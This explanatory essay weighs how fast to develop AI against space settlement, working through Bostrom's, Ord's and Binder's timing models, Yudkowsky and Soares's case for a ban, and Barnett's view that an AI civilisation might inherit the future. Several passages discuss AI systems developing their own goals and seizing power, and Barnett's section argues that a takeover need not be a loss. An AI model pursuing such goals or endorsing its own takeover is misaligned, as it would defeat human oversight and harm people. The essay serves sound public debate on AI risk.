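# How fast to develop AI, compared with space settlement and other frontier technologies

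## What it means to pace AI, space settlement and other technologies

Artificial intelligence, space settlement and a few other frontier technologies, such as synthetic biology and climate engineering, could bring very large gains and could also do very large harm. Societies can influence when these technologies arrive, because governments and companies can spend more or less on one, halt it for a while, or put one ahead of another. Pacing a technology means deliberately setting how fast it advances, by slowing it, pausing it or attaching conditions to each step. Unplanned delays, such as a rocket flying two years late because its engines kept failing, do not count as pacing.

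Debates about pacing often mix three questions: how fast AI should develop, considered by itself; which technology should come first; and how much money and attention each deserves now. Answering one usually leaves the other two open. Someone may want AI to develop much more slowly and still see no reason to spend anything on Mars. Someone else may think that a city on Mars matters enormously in the long run but should get almost nothing this decade, because they expect it to be far cheaper to build once robots can do the work.

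### Risk and time

The largest harm at issue is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe.

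The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small rates add up over time. If the rate stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 for one year, 0.99 × 0.99 for two, and 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.61, for fifty. The risk over fifty years is therefore about 39 percent. It is lower than 50 percent because each year's risk applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. At 0.1 percent a year, the fifty-year risk is about 5 percent.

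State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Holding nuclear arsenals is the usual example, since every further year brings another chance of war or a false alarm. Transition risk comes from taking a step, such as building a new technology, however long the step takes. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) illustrates both with a medical analogy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.) A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of death each day without treatment. Surgery carries a much larger risk, but only once. It may be better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the patient could die before the operation.

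How long to wait then depends on two rates. Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with the simple rule that the best time to take the step is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. As an invented example, suppose the background hazard is 1 percent a year, a successful step would end it, and the step now has an 80 percent chance of success. If another year of research would raise that chance to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, it is worth waiting the year. Once the chance reaches 90 percent and another year would add only half a percentage point, waiting is no longer worthwhile. The rule is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured either rate.

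The right pace also depends on whose welfare counts. The impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on our choices, while the person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the chance that AI kills everyone from 10 percent to 9, and assume, generously, that without the delay AI would have prevented all ordinary deaths during those ten years. Bostrom puts current deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, so the delay would lead to about 620 million deaths. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, so on the person-affecting view the delay does more harm than good. The impersonal view also counts everyone who would have lived afterwards. If each life counts equally, that view favours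 the delay if the future would hold more than about 62 billion people.

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones. At 3 percent a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 23 percent of the same benefit today, and one a century away for about 5 percent. Bostrom uses discounting to represent pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later. His model accounts separately for the chance of dying before enjoying it. In the model, discounting usually favours delay, because it reduces the weight of the centuries of extra life that a successful AI might bring, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. Discounting can instead favour haste if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now.

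### Forms of pacing

The mildest form of pacing is slower growth, in which work continues but with fewer computer chips, less money or fewer launches a year. A pause halts a technology's advance for a set time or until its developers meet a condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing for a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

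Pacing can also mean setting a condition that developers must meet before the next step. Crewed spaceflight already works like this. NASA has hired two companies to build Moon landers, and both must complete uncrewed demonstrations before any astronaut rides down in one, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA: Starship to dock with Orion in Earth orbit*. Such a rule adds little delay if the test goes well, but makes the crew wait if it doesn't. Its value depends on the quality of the test, and NASA's own safety advisory panel has raised concerns about requiring just one uncrewed landing from each company.

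Developers can also build a system quickly and then delay its use. For many settings of his model, Bostrom favours moving fast to AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas) and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would let safety researchers study the actual system. But a finished system can be stolen, or can do damage inside the laboratory, before anyone decides to deploy it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Any of these delays may also have option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

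### AI in late 2026

Nobody has yet built superintelligence. The pace of AI progress is easiest to see on a test that people also take. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, the level of a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025 a model from the same company worked from the original wording within the contest's time limit and scored 35, the level of a gold medal. That result is more than a year old, and newer systems have gone further. A contest score is a narrow measure, since the problems are short and have known answers, unlike most research problems.

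Forecasts of where this leads vary enormously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060. The 2023 survey also asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, but there the 50 percent date was 2116. The 69-year gap between the two wordings suggests that many respondents held no firm view, and the survey predates most of the recent progress, so it is better evidence of how uncertain the experts were than of when anything will happen.

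### Human spaceflight in late 2026

Spaceflight has moved more slowly than AI, and its progress is easier to measure. In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon and back on Artemis II, part of NASA's programme to return people to the lunar surface. It was the first crewed Moon mission in more than half a century, according to *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027*. The next flight, Artemis III, was once meant to land on the Moon. Under the plans NASA (2026) set out in the autumn, it will instead spend 14 days in Earth orbit in 2027, docking with test versions of SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers. The landing has moved to Artemis IV, in 2028. NASA intends to delay choosing a lander for as long as it can, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, and wants to arrive before China, which aims to land its own astronauts by 2030.

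The 2028 date depends on things nobody has done. SpaceX's lander, a version of its very large Starship rocket, must refuel in Earth orbit with supercold propellants. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) notes that SpaceX had not demonstrated this by mid-November and expects to try early in 2027. The company's uncrewed lunar landing has already slipped from a target of March 2027, which Reuters reported in February, to late 2027, which the company was expecting by October.

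Reusable heavy launch is further along. Starship lifted off on its fifteenth test flight on 13 November 2026 and orbited Earth 14 times, according to The Vanguard USA. On 14 November SpaceX caught the returning upper stage in the arms of its launch tower, which no one had done before. The booster did not return to the tower on that flight, although SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier ones. Mike Wall notes in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026) that the company has reflown boosters twice but has yet to show that it can do so rapidly. Elon Musk, its chief executive, talks of 10,000 launches a year by 2030, because SpaceX wants to deploy 100,000 satellites for internet service and a million more to serve as data centres for AI. If those plans hold, much of the early demand for cheap heavy launch will come from AI, and settlers would benefit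 only as a by-product.

Musk had planned to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028, but by February 2026 he put the first departures "about 5 to 7 years" away, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* reports. He now wants a "self-growing city" on the Moon first, because he thinks it possible in under ten years, compared with twenty or more for Mars, an estimate reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026) reports that in July he spoke of taking tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within a decade. He admitted that this figure was rather outrageous, since only a dozen or so people have ever been there.

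NASA plans something more modest, an outpost near the lunar south pole that would depend on supplies from Earth. It has set up a ten-year contract worth at most $10 billion for robotic cargo deliveries, partly to supply the outpost. Creech, in *NASA's Human Landing System*, dates the delivery of a surface habitat to fiscal year 2033 at the earliest. Nobody has a funded programme to build a self-sufficient settlement, meaning a community off Earth that would survive if all supplies from Earth stopped.

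### Whether self-sufficient settlements are possible at all

Around 2014, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined whether people will ever settle other stars in communities that could function without Earth, and concluded that they probably could. Most of the obstacles he listed have at least a candidate solution. Weightlessness damages bones and muscles, but a rotating ship can imitate gravity. Shielding stops cosmic radiation, though it adds mass. The energy needed is huge but not absurd. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that accelerating a two-tonne craft to a tenth of the speed of light and stopping it again would take at least about five days of the world's 2007 electricity production.

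Beckstead was least sure about the last step, building a civilisation on arrival, which any Moon or Mars settlement would also have to do. Stross, the one pessimist among his four interviewees, thought that today's industrial civilisation probably needs at least a billion people to run, and found it extremely hard to see how a colony could replace it with fewer than hundreds of thousands. By that standard, Musk's tens of thousands would be too few by a factor of about ten, even if they all arrived. Beckstead answered that machines able to do nearly everything people do could build the settlement for them. Stross largely agreed, but was less sure that such machines would ever exist. On both men's accounts, then, whether settlement is feasible depends heavily on progress in AI, which bears directly on which technology should come first.

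Beckstead says that his review took 36 hours and relied a good deal on interviews and Wikipedia. He gave some weight to finding no book or scientific paper that argued settlement is impossible in principle. This may mean little, since one of his interviewees, Geoffrey Landis, told him that most people at NASA had not thought deeply about the question. The US National Research Council was more guarded in 2014, saying that no one could yet tell whether settlements off Earth might outlast humanity's presence on it. Beckstead's case is decent evidence that no known law of physics rules out settlement, but he did not try to estimate when it might happen.

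### Five positions

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about what to do. Some would put safety before speed, because an existential catastrophe would destroy everything that could have come after it, while a delay would lose only a little. Others want speed because many people alive today will die of age or disease if the benefits come late. A third group thinks faster progress is the way to safety, because a richer and more capable world would get through its dangerous period sooner. Supporters of differential technological development would speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Some critics think present problems, such as poverty and the harm AI already does, should get money and attention before either superintelligence or Mars.

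## The case for putting safety before speed

The best-known argument for putting safety first starts by asking how much speed is worth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) noted that stars are already burning through energy that could support an enormous number of people living near them, so each year of delay in spreading beyond the solar system loses lives that could have been lived. He argued that this loss supports caution, even though his rough estimate of it is so large that it seems to call for the fastest possible progress.

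### The cost of delay

Bostrom limits the calculation to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes it to contain about ten trillion (10¹³) stars and assumes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than Earth does now. Multiplying the two gives 10²³ people alive at once. If each of them lived for a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, every second of delay would forgo roughly 3 × 10¹³ lives, which Bostrom rounds down to "over ten trillion".

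That is his conservative estimate. If minds could run on computers, he thinks the resources of one star might power 10⁴² operations a second, compared with perhaps 10¹⁷ for a human brain. The loss would then be about 10²⁹ lives a second. The argument does not depend on this higher number.

This loss consists of people who would never exist, so it counts only on something like the impersonal view. Bostrom also assumes that their lives would be worth living, that the welfare of different people can be added together, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, would usually accept all of this and so conclude that bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than nearly anything else a philanthropist could attempt.

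### Why risk outweighs delay

Rushing might prevent space settlement altogether. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

He gives no derivation, but the figure is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. If the chance of reaching it is 90 percent, its expected length is 900 million years. If the chance rises to 91 percent, humanity could start about 11 million years late and still expect the same 900 million. The vast population doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides. The result depends on the length of the delay relative to the length of the future. A ten-year delay shortens a billion-year future by one part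 in 100 million, so it is worthwhile if it improves the odds of survival by more than that.

The billion years is an assumption, and the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that it is a generous one if later centuries will be as dangerous as this one. The person-affecting view also changes the result by giving speed much more weight, as Bostrom accepted.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Ord makes the same comparison more generally. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Making all progress come a year sooner moves the curve one year to the left, which in effect replaces one year at today's level with one extra year at the level humanity reaches at the end. The gain from this doesn't grow with the length of the future, whereas the gain from a better chance of survival does,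 because it multiplies the entire area. If humanity would spend most of a million-year future at a steady high level, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in near-term survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. Faster progress could still be worth more if the value of the future were concentrated in a brief peak, or if the curve ended far above its average height.

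All this assumes that some outside event, such as the death of the Sun, fixes when humanity ends. If humanity instead destroys itself with a technology it invents, speeding everything up also brings that invention closer. In Ord's simplest model of this case, a one-year advance skips a year at today's level, which makes the future slightly worse. He adds that the advance could still make the future better if skipping the year also skipped that year's risk.

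Discounting threatens the argument more than Bostrom's brief treatment suggests. He says the argument can tolerate some discounting, but it can tolerate only a little. At 3 percent a year, a ten-year delay takes about 26 percent off the value of everything that comes after settlement, and hardly any safety measure could make up for that. Even at 0.1 percent a year, the delay removes about 1 percent, roughly what the percentage point of safety adds. Ord rejects pure time preference altogether. He cites experiments in which people cared little about when a benefit to someone else would arrive, and he sees strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live. Most moral philosophers agree with him, but Bostrom's result won't hold for governments that discount future welfare.

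A ten-year delay to a Mars settlement would lose the same minute fraction of the long-term future as a ten-year delay to superintelligence, assuming each pushes back everything after it by a decade. The size of the cosmos is therefore no reason to hurry to Mars, and anyone who wants to hurry has to show that a settlement would lower existential risk. But the small loss from delay isn't a reason to delay either, since holding back a rocket that threatens no one would gain nothing. Bostrom's maxim is to minimise existential risk, and it favours going slowly only where that lowers the risk.

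### Galaxies slipping out of reach

Waiting also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Space is expanding, and in the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything sent from here to catch them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius, after factoring out the expansion, shrinks by about one light year every year.

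The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion each year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times as large, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord grants that this might seem to demand a "grand strategy of haste", but he thinks only the relative loss matters, and it is tiny.

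The table sets this loss beside the cost of simply starting late, using the billion-year future from before.

| Length of delay | Share of a billion-year future lost | Share of reachable galaxies lost, from Ord |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 1% | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 10% | about 2% |

For a ten-year delay, the two losses total about one part in 80 million. If civilisation could last for trillions of years, as the longest-lived stars will, the first loss would almost vanish and the expansion of space would account for most of the total. The proportions hardly change for slower ships, down to about 2 percent of the speed of light. Ord warns that the standard cosmological model isn't settled, and that these limits might not apply without accelerating expansion.

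Both losses are small compared with the risk of extinction during the wait. Ord puts the lifespan of a typical species at roughly a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of very roughly one in a million a year. That is about 800 times the other two yearly losses from delay combined. If human-made dangers such as nuclear war add 0.1 percent a year, the ratio is closer to a million. These risks count against waiting only if AI or settlement would have removed them. Where that is true, they are the main harm from delay and the basis for arguing that faster progress is the way to safety.

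### From cheap delay to slower AI

Bostrom did not claim in his 2003 paper that AI in particular should slow down. His argument supports that conclusion only if slowing AI would lower the total chance of catastrophe, rather than merely postpone it. If superintelligence would carry a 10 percent risk whether it arrived in 2030 or 2050, waiting until 2050 would only extend the present world by twenty years. Those years would matter a great deal to the people living in them, but very little on Bostrom's scale.

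Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the most forceful version of the added premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for many years. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that building superhuman AI leads to loss of control by default, even without malice or an unlucky accident.

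Their reasoning begins with how developers make these systems. In gradient descent, a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside an AI model, each in the direction that improves its output. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review in India's World of the book of the same name, puts the number of adjustable values in the trillions and treats this process as central to the argument, because nobody understands what happens inside the finished network. Developers can check whether the outputs are useful, but many different goals could lead to the same useful outputs during training, and some of those goals would lead to very different behaviour once the system had more power.

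Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban because they conclude that sufficiently intelligent AIs will develop goals of their own that bring them into conflict with people, and that the AIs would win easily.

If they are right, the case for the ban does not depend on settling the Virgo Supercluster. Someone who cared only about their own family would have reason enough to support it. On their view, the benefit of stopping is also unusually clear, since humanity avoids the catastrophe for as long as nobody builds the system. But if developers went back to the same methods after a halt, the halt would only have postponed the catastrophe, so even on this view something has to improve in the meantime.

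The weakest part of the case is its confidence that a superintelligent AI's goals would almost certainly be dangerous. Nobody can read an AI's goals, which is a good reason to think they might be dangerous but a much weaker reason to be nearly certain, and nobody can check because no superintelligence exists. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* breaks the general argument for AI risk into steps and finds gaps in it. For a catastrophe to happen, superhuman AI must either destroy humanity quickly, through extraordinary abilities or very destructive ideas, or gain control of the future gradually by gathering power and resources. Each route needs its own support, although AI Impacts allows that the gaps may be fillable.

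The case for putting safety before speed doesn't require near-certainty, however. Suppose the risk from AI is only 1 percent, and ten more years of work would remove a tenth of it. The delay would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is about 80,000 times the loss from delay shown in the table and 100 times the natural extinction risk over the same decade. But the gain disappears if people face a human-made risk of 0.01 percent a year that a successful AI would have ended. Someone can accept every step of Bostrom's argument and still favour haste if they think the world is dangerous enough without AI.

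### If AI inherits the future

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, accepts much of this reasoning for asteroids but rejects it for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, whereas an AI that killed or overpowered everyone might settle it itself. If the AIs that did so were conscious, or had preferences that mattered morally, the future could still contain an immense amount of value. Barnett thinks this would be a terrible outcome for the people who died, but not the loss of future value that Bostrom had in mind.

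Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically curtail its potential. A thriving civilisation of AIs would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so by this definition an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe only if what followed was much worse than what humanity would have achieved. Barnett suspects that most people who favour delay on these grounds are relying on a preference for the human species as such, which he calls speciesist. He compares replacement by AI to the ordinary replacement of each generation by the next.

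He allows that a utilitarian case for delay could rest on the claim that AIs won't be conscious, that they will cause great suffering, or that their goals will produce less well-being than human goals, but he says advocates of delay seldom argue for any of these. Since he thinks nobody knows which civilisation would be better, he would set the distant future aside and consider people alive today, who he believes would lose from a delay.

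The strength of the objection depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. If it would be worth half as much as a human one, preventing a takeover saves half as much value, and the break-even reduction in takeover risk for a ten-year delay rises from about one in 80 million to one in 40 million. Even if it would be 99 percent as good, a reduction of one in 800,000 would make up for the lost time. The argument for safety fails only if the AI future would be, on average, about as good as the human one or better.

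Barnett's critics have given several reasons to expect it to be worse. Children inherit genes and culture from their parents, so they share many of their parents' values, whereas an AI with goals nobody chose may share very few. Barnett answers that future AIs won't be drawn at random from all possible minds, because developers will have trained them on human writing. Critics also reply that an AI willing to seize power by force is unlikely to be a worthy successor, and that a society with time to deliberate could design a better one. The AIs might also feel nothing. Barnett considers that unlikely because several leading theories of consciousness don't require a biological brain, but the question is still open.

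Not knowing whether an AI or a human future would be better doesn't obviously make the two equal in expected value, either. If there is an even chance that an AI civilisation would be worthless, it would have to be twice as good as the human future in the other half of cases to match it on average. That could be true, because a human future could also go badly, but it needs an argument as much as the opposite claim does. Uncertainty also gives some reason to wait, because people could hand control to AIs later but could not take it back once they had lost it. Barnett answers that delay might itself entrench human values that are worse than the alternative.

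Barnett is right that the usual argument is missing a premise. Many people will gladly supply it by saying that they value humanity's survival for its own sake. Preferring human descendants to excellent robots isn't a mistake in reasoning, and Barnett doesn't object to it as long as people don't call the result impartial utilitarianism.

### If AI never arrives

A different objection comes from within longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Beckstead's exchange with Stross suggested that interstellar settlement may be impossible without advanced AI. If humanity permanently gave up AI out of fear, people might live on Earth in conditions much like today's for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed them all. That would also be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, because humanity would have lost nearly everything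 its future could have held.

This objection is serious against a permanent ban but weak against a delay, because a delay of ten years, or even a thousand, would leave almost all of the future intact. But nobody can guarantee that a long pause will end. A government that had built its authority on enforcing the pause might not want to lift it, or the knowledge needed to resume might disappear. If a pause lowered the risk from AI by two percentage points but created a three-point chance that AI never arrives, it would do more harm than good on Bostrom's own terms. Lost years count for almost nothing in his framework, but the chance of losing the future altogether counts in full, whether AI or its absence is the cause.

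One response is to hold back only the most dangerous systems. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes closing off uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence "at least for a while" and building many other kinds of AI in the meantime. More limited systems could continue to advance science and preserve the skills needed to restart later. They might never be enough for interstellar settlement, but the restriction would only have to be temporary. A permanent ban would also have to survive every change of government and opinion for tens of thousands of years. That seems much less likely than a pause that ends too early, though nobody has a good estimate of either.

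### Very small chances of very large gains

The last objection is to multiplying enormous values by tiny probabilities. Bostrom writes that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement, this will outweigh their effect on its timing. Taken literally, this principle has strange implications. A population of 10²³, replaced every century for a billion years, comes to 10³⁰ lives. Raising the chance of that future by one part in 10²⁰ is then worth 10 billion lives in expectation. Someone who strictly maximises expected value should choose that increase over the certain rescue of 5 billion people from a disaster that humanity would survive anyway. Most people find this absurd, and many take it as a sign that the method is flawed.

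One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but the results depend on how one divides up the choices. A million precautions might each lower the risk by one in a million and fall below the cut-off, even though together they would remove a large danger. Another remedy is to say that extra lives add less and less value once there are enough of them. Bostrom notes that his conclusion can still hold under some views of this kind, provided that a significant part of what matters keeps growing with the number of lives.

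The case for putting safety before speed depends less on tiny probabilities than the phrase "the slightest effect" suggests. If an international agreement lowered the risk from AI by a whole percentage point, the change would be comparable to the risks people insure their houses against. But a single donor or researcher may have only a minute effect on the total risk, and nobody can tell whether an effect of one in a billion is even in the right direction. A project meant to make AI safer might just as easily speed up its development.

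## The case for speed on behalf of people alive today

A ten-year delay is a tiny part of a billion-year future, but hundreds of millions of people alive today would die during it. Bostrom considered the question from their perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), more than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*. He adopts the person-affecting view and asks when superintelligence should arrive if the only aim is to give existing people long and good lives. He sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

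Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for almost nothing. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery on a patient who is already dying, so refusing the operation is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. But the analogy only works if the surgery treats the disease. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence (one that pursues the goals people intend) to cure all diseases and make old bodies young again, and nearly all his results depend on this.

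### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Launching means putting the system into full use, which he treats as a single event to keep the mathematics simple. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of 73, and rounding. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

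Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97 percent.

When a reader took Bostrom to be calling a 97 percent risk acceptable, he replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk. He added that it ignores many other important things, such as how the gains and losses fall on different people. The misreading is understandable, since his paper puts these figures under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

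The threshold is so high because the life he hopes to gain is 35 times as long as the life at stake. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, one person in 40 dies each year before an AI launch, and one in 1,400 after a successful one. The risk that a launch would kill everyone falls at a steady rate k, so if k is 0.1, the risk falls by roughly a tenth each year.

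Call the current risk p. A short wait is worthwhile if the added safety is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. Per person and per year of waiting, the added safety is worth k × p × 1,400 life-years, and people also get the year of ordinary life they spend waiting. The loss is 1/40 × (1 − p) × 1,400, because one person in 40 dies and misses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Gains and losses balance when

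p = (1/40 − 1/1,400) / (k + 1/40).

It is better to wait until the risk falls to this level, and then launch. For k = 0.1 the level is about 19 percent, so a world that starts with a 50 percent risk should wait about 9.5 years. For k = 0.5 the level is 4.6 percent, which the same world takes about 4.8 years to reach. For k = 0.02 it is 54 percent, so that world should launch at once.

The formula agrees with the waiting times that Bostrom lists, but his rates must first be converted to k because he gives the percentage by which the risk falls over a full year. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to a k of about 0.105 and a wait of 9.4 years from a 50 percent risk, while 50 percent a year corresponds to about 0.69 and a wait of 3.9 years. The 14.3-year wait he lists for a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year looks like a slip, because the formula gives about 31 years.

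Very slow and very fast safety progress both shorten the wait. When progress is very slow, another year of research removes too little risk to make up for that year's deaths. Waiting is well worth it when progress is very fast, but the necessary research is soon done. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the wait is about 4 years when the rate of safety progress, k, is 0.03. It peaks at 9.6 years near k = 0.08 and falls to 3 years at k = 1.

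With a starting risk of 50 percent and k = 0.1, launching immediately gives an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 9.5 years raises that to about 900. Waiting 40 years would bring the AI risk below 1 percent, but the average would drop to about 540, because 63 percent of the people alive at the start would already have died.

Bostrom's model assumes that one person in 40 dies every year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the actual number. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most people die late in life, so the current death rate is only about 0.8 percent a year. Using 0.8 percent in the formula instead of 2.5 percent lowers the risk at which to launch from 19 percent to about 7 percent and lengthens the wait from 9.5 years to about 20. The best wait is probably somewhere between 9.5 and 20 years, since today's population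 would die at a rising rate as it aged. The constant rate simplifies the mathematics, but it considerably overstates how many people would die during the wait.

The choice of whose survival to count matters even more. Binder's 2021 model has much the same structure, but its background hazard is the chance that humanity dies out from other causes. If that hazard is 0.1 percent a year and k is 0.1, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 percent. The risk takes about 39 years to fall that far from 50 percent. Almost the whole difference between accepting a 1 percent risk and a 19 percent risk comes from counting ordinary deaths. A leader who cares mostly about their own survival therefore has a reason to launch long before it would be best for humanity.

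### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom adds further assumptions one at a time. The table gives the waits he calculates for a starting risk of 50 percent, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
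| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference when safety improves slowly. At 3 percent a year, a rate many economists would consider ordinary, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The threshold for launching now rather than never then drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent threshold therefore holds only for people who value a year in the distant future as much as next year.

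A better life after the launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner, because people spend each year of waiting in worse conditions. But with a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, people facing a risk above about 34 percent should still wait, however wonderful life after the launch would be. Dying before the launch and dying in it both forfeit that life, so people should still choose the date that gives them the best chance of reaching it.

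Risk aversion lengthens the wait again. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He therefore uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which each additional year of life adds somewhat less value than the one before. If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people with these preferences would still launch when it reached about 21 percent.

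### The old, the sick and the poor

People alive today have strongly conflicting interests in the launch date, which an average hides. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, whereas a cancer patient may have only months to live. Poor or miserable people also have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst-off, therefore usually favours an earlier date. The younger populations of poor countries don't cancel this out because, as Bostrom points out, people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

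One way of deciding who is worst off favors a later launch. If about seventy years make a full life and more add little, then the old have already had their share, and an early launch mainly threatens the young. Bostrom accepts that this view would significantly lengthen the best wait. He rejects it because he thinks the illness and loneliness that now come with old age lead people to undervalue those years, and he expects superintelligence to relieve both. He cites Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence that old people in poor health still want to live, but little evidence about whether anyone would value a 900th year.

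### Hurrying first and pausing later

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to fall fastest just after developers have built AGI, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He thinks they will solve the easier problems first, and then progress will slow again.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for one year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to about 39 percent by the time AGI arrives. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years, which nearly halves the risk to about 20 percent, and then launch.

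If decision-makers could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in the model is to skip the five years, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. Acceleration is less attractive when the starting risk is higher. At a starting risk of 80 percent, the best launch date in this scenario is 2.2 years after AGI would have arrived anyway.

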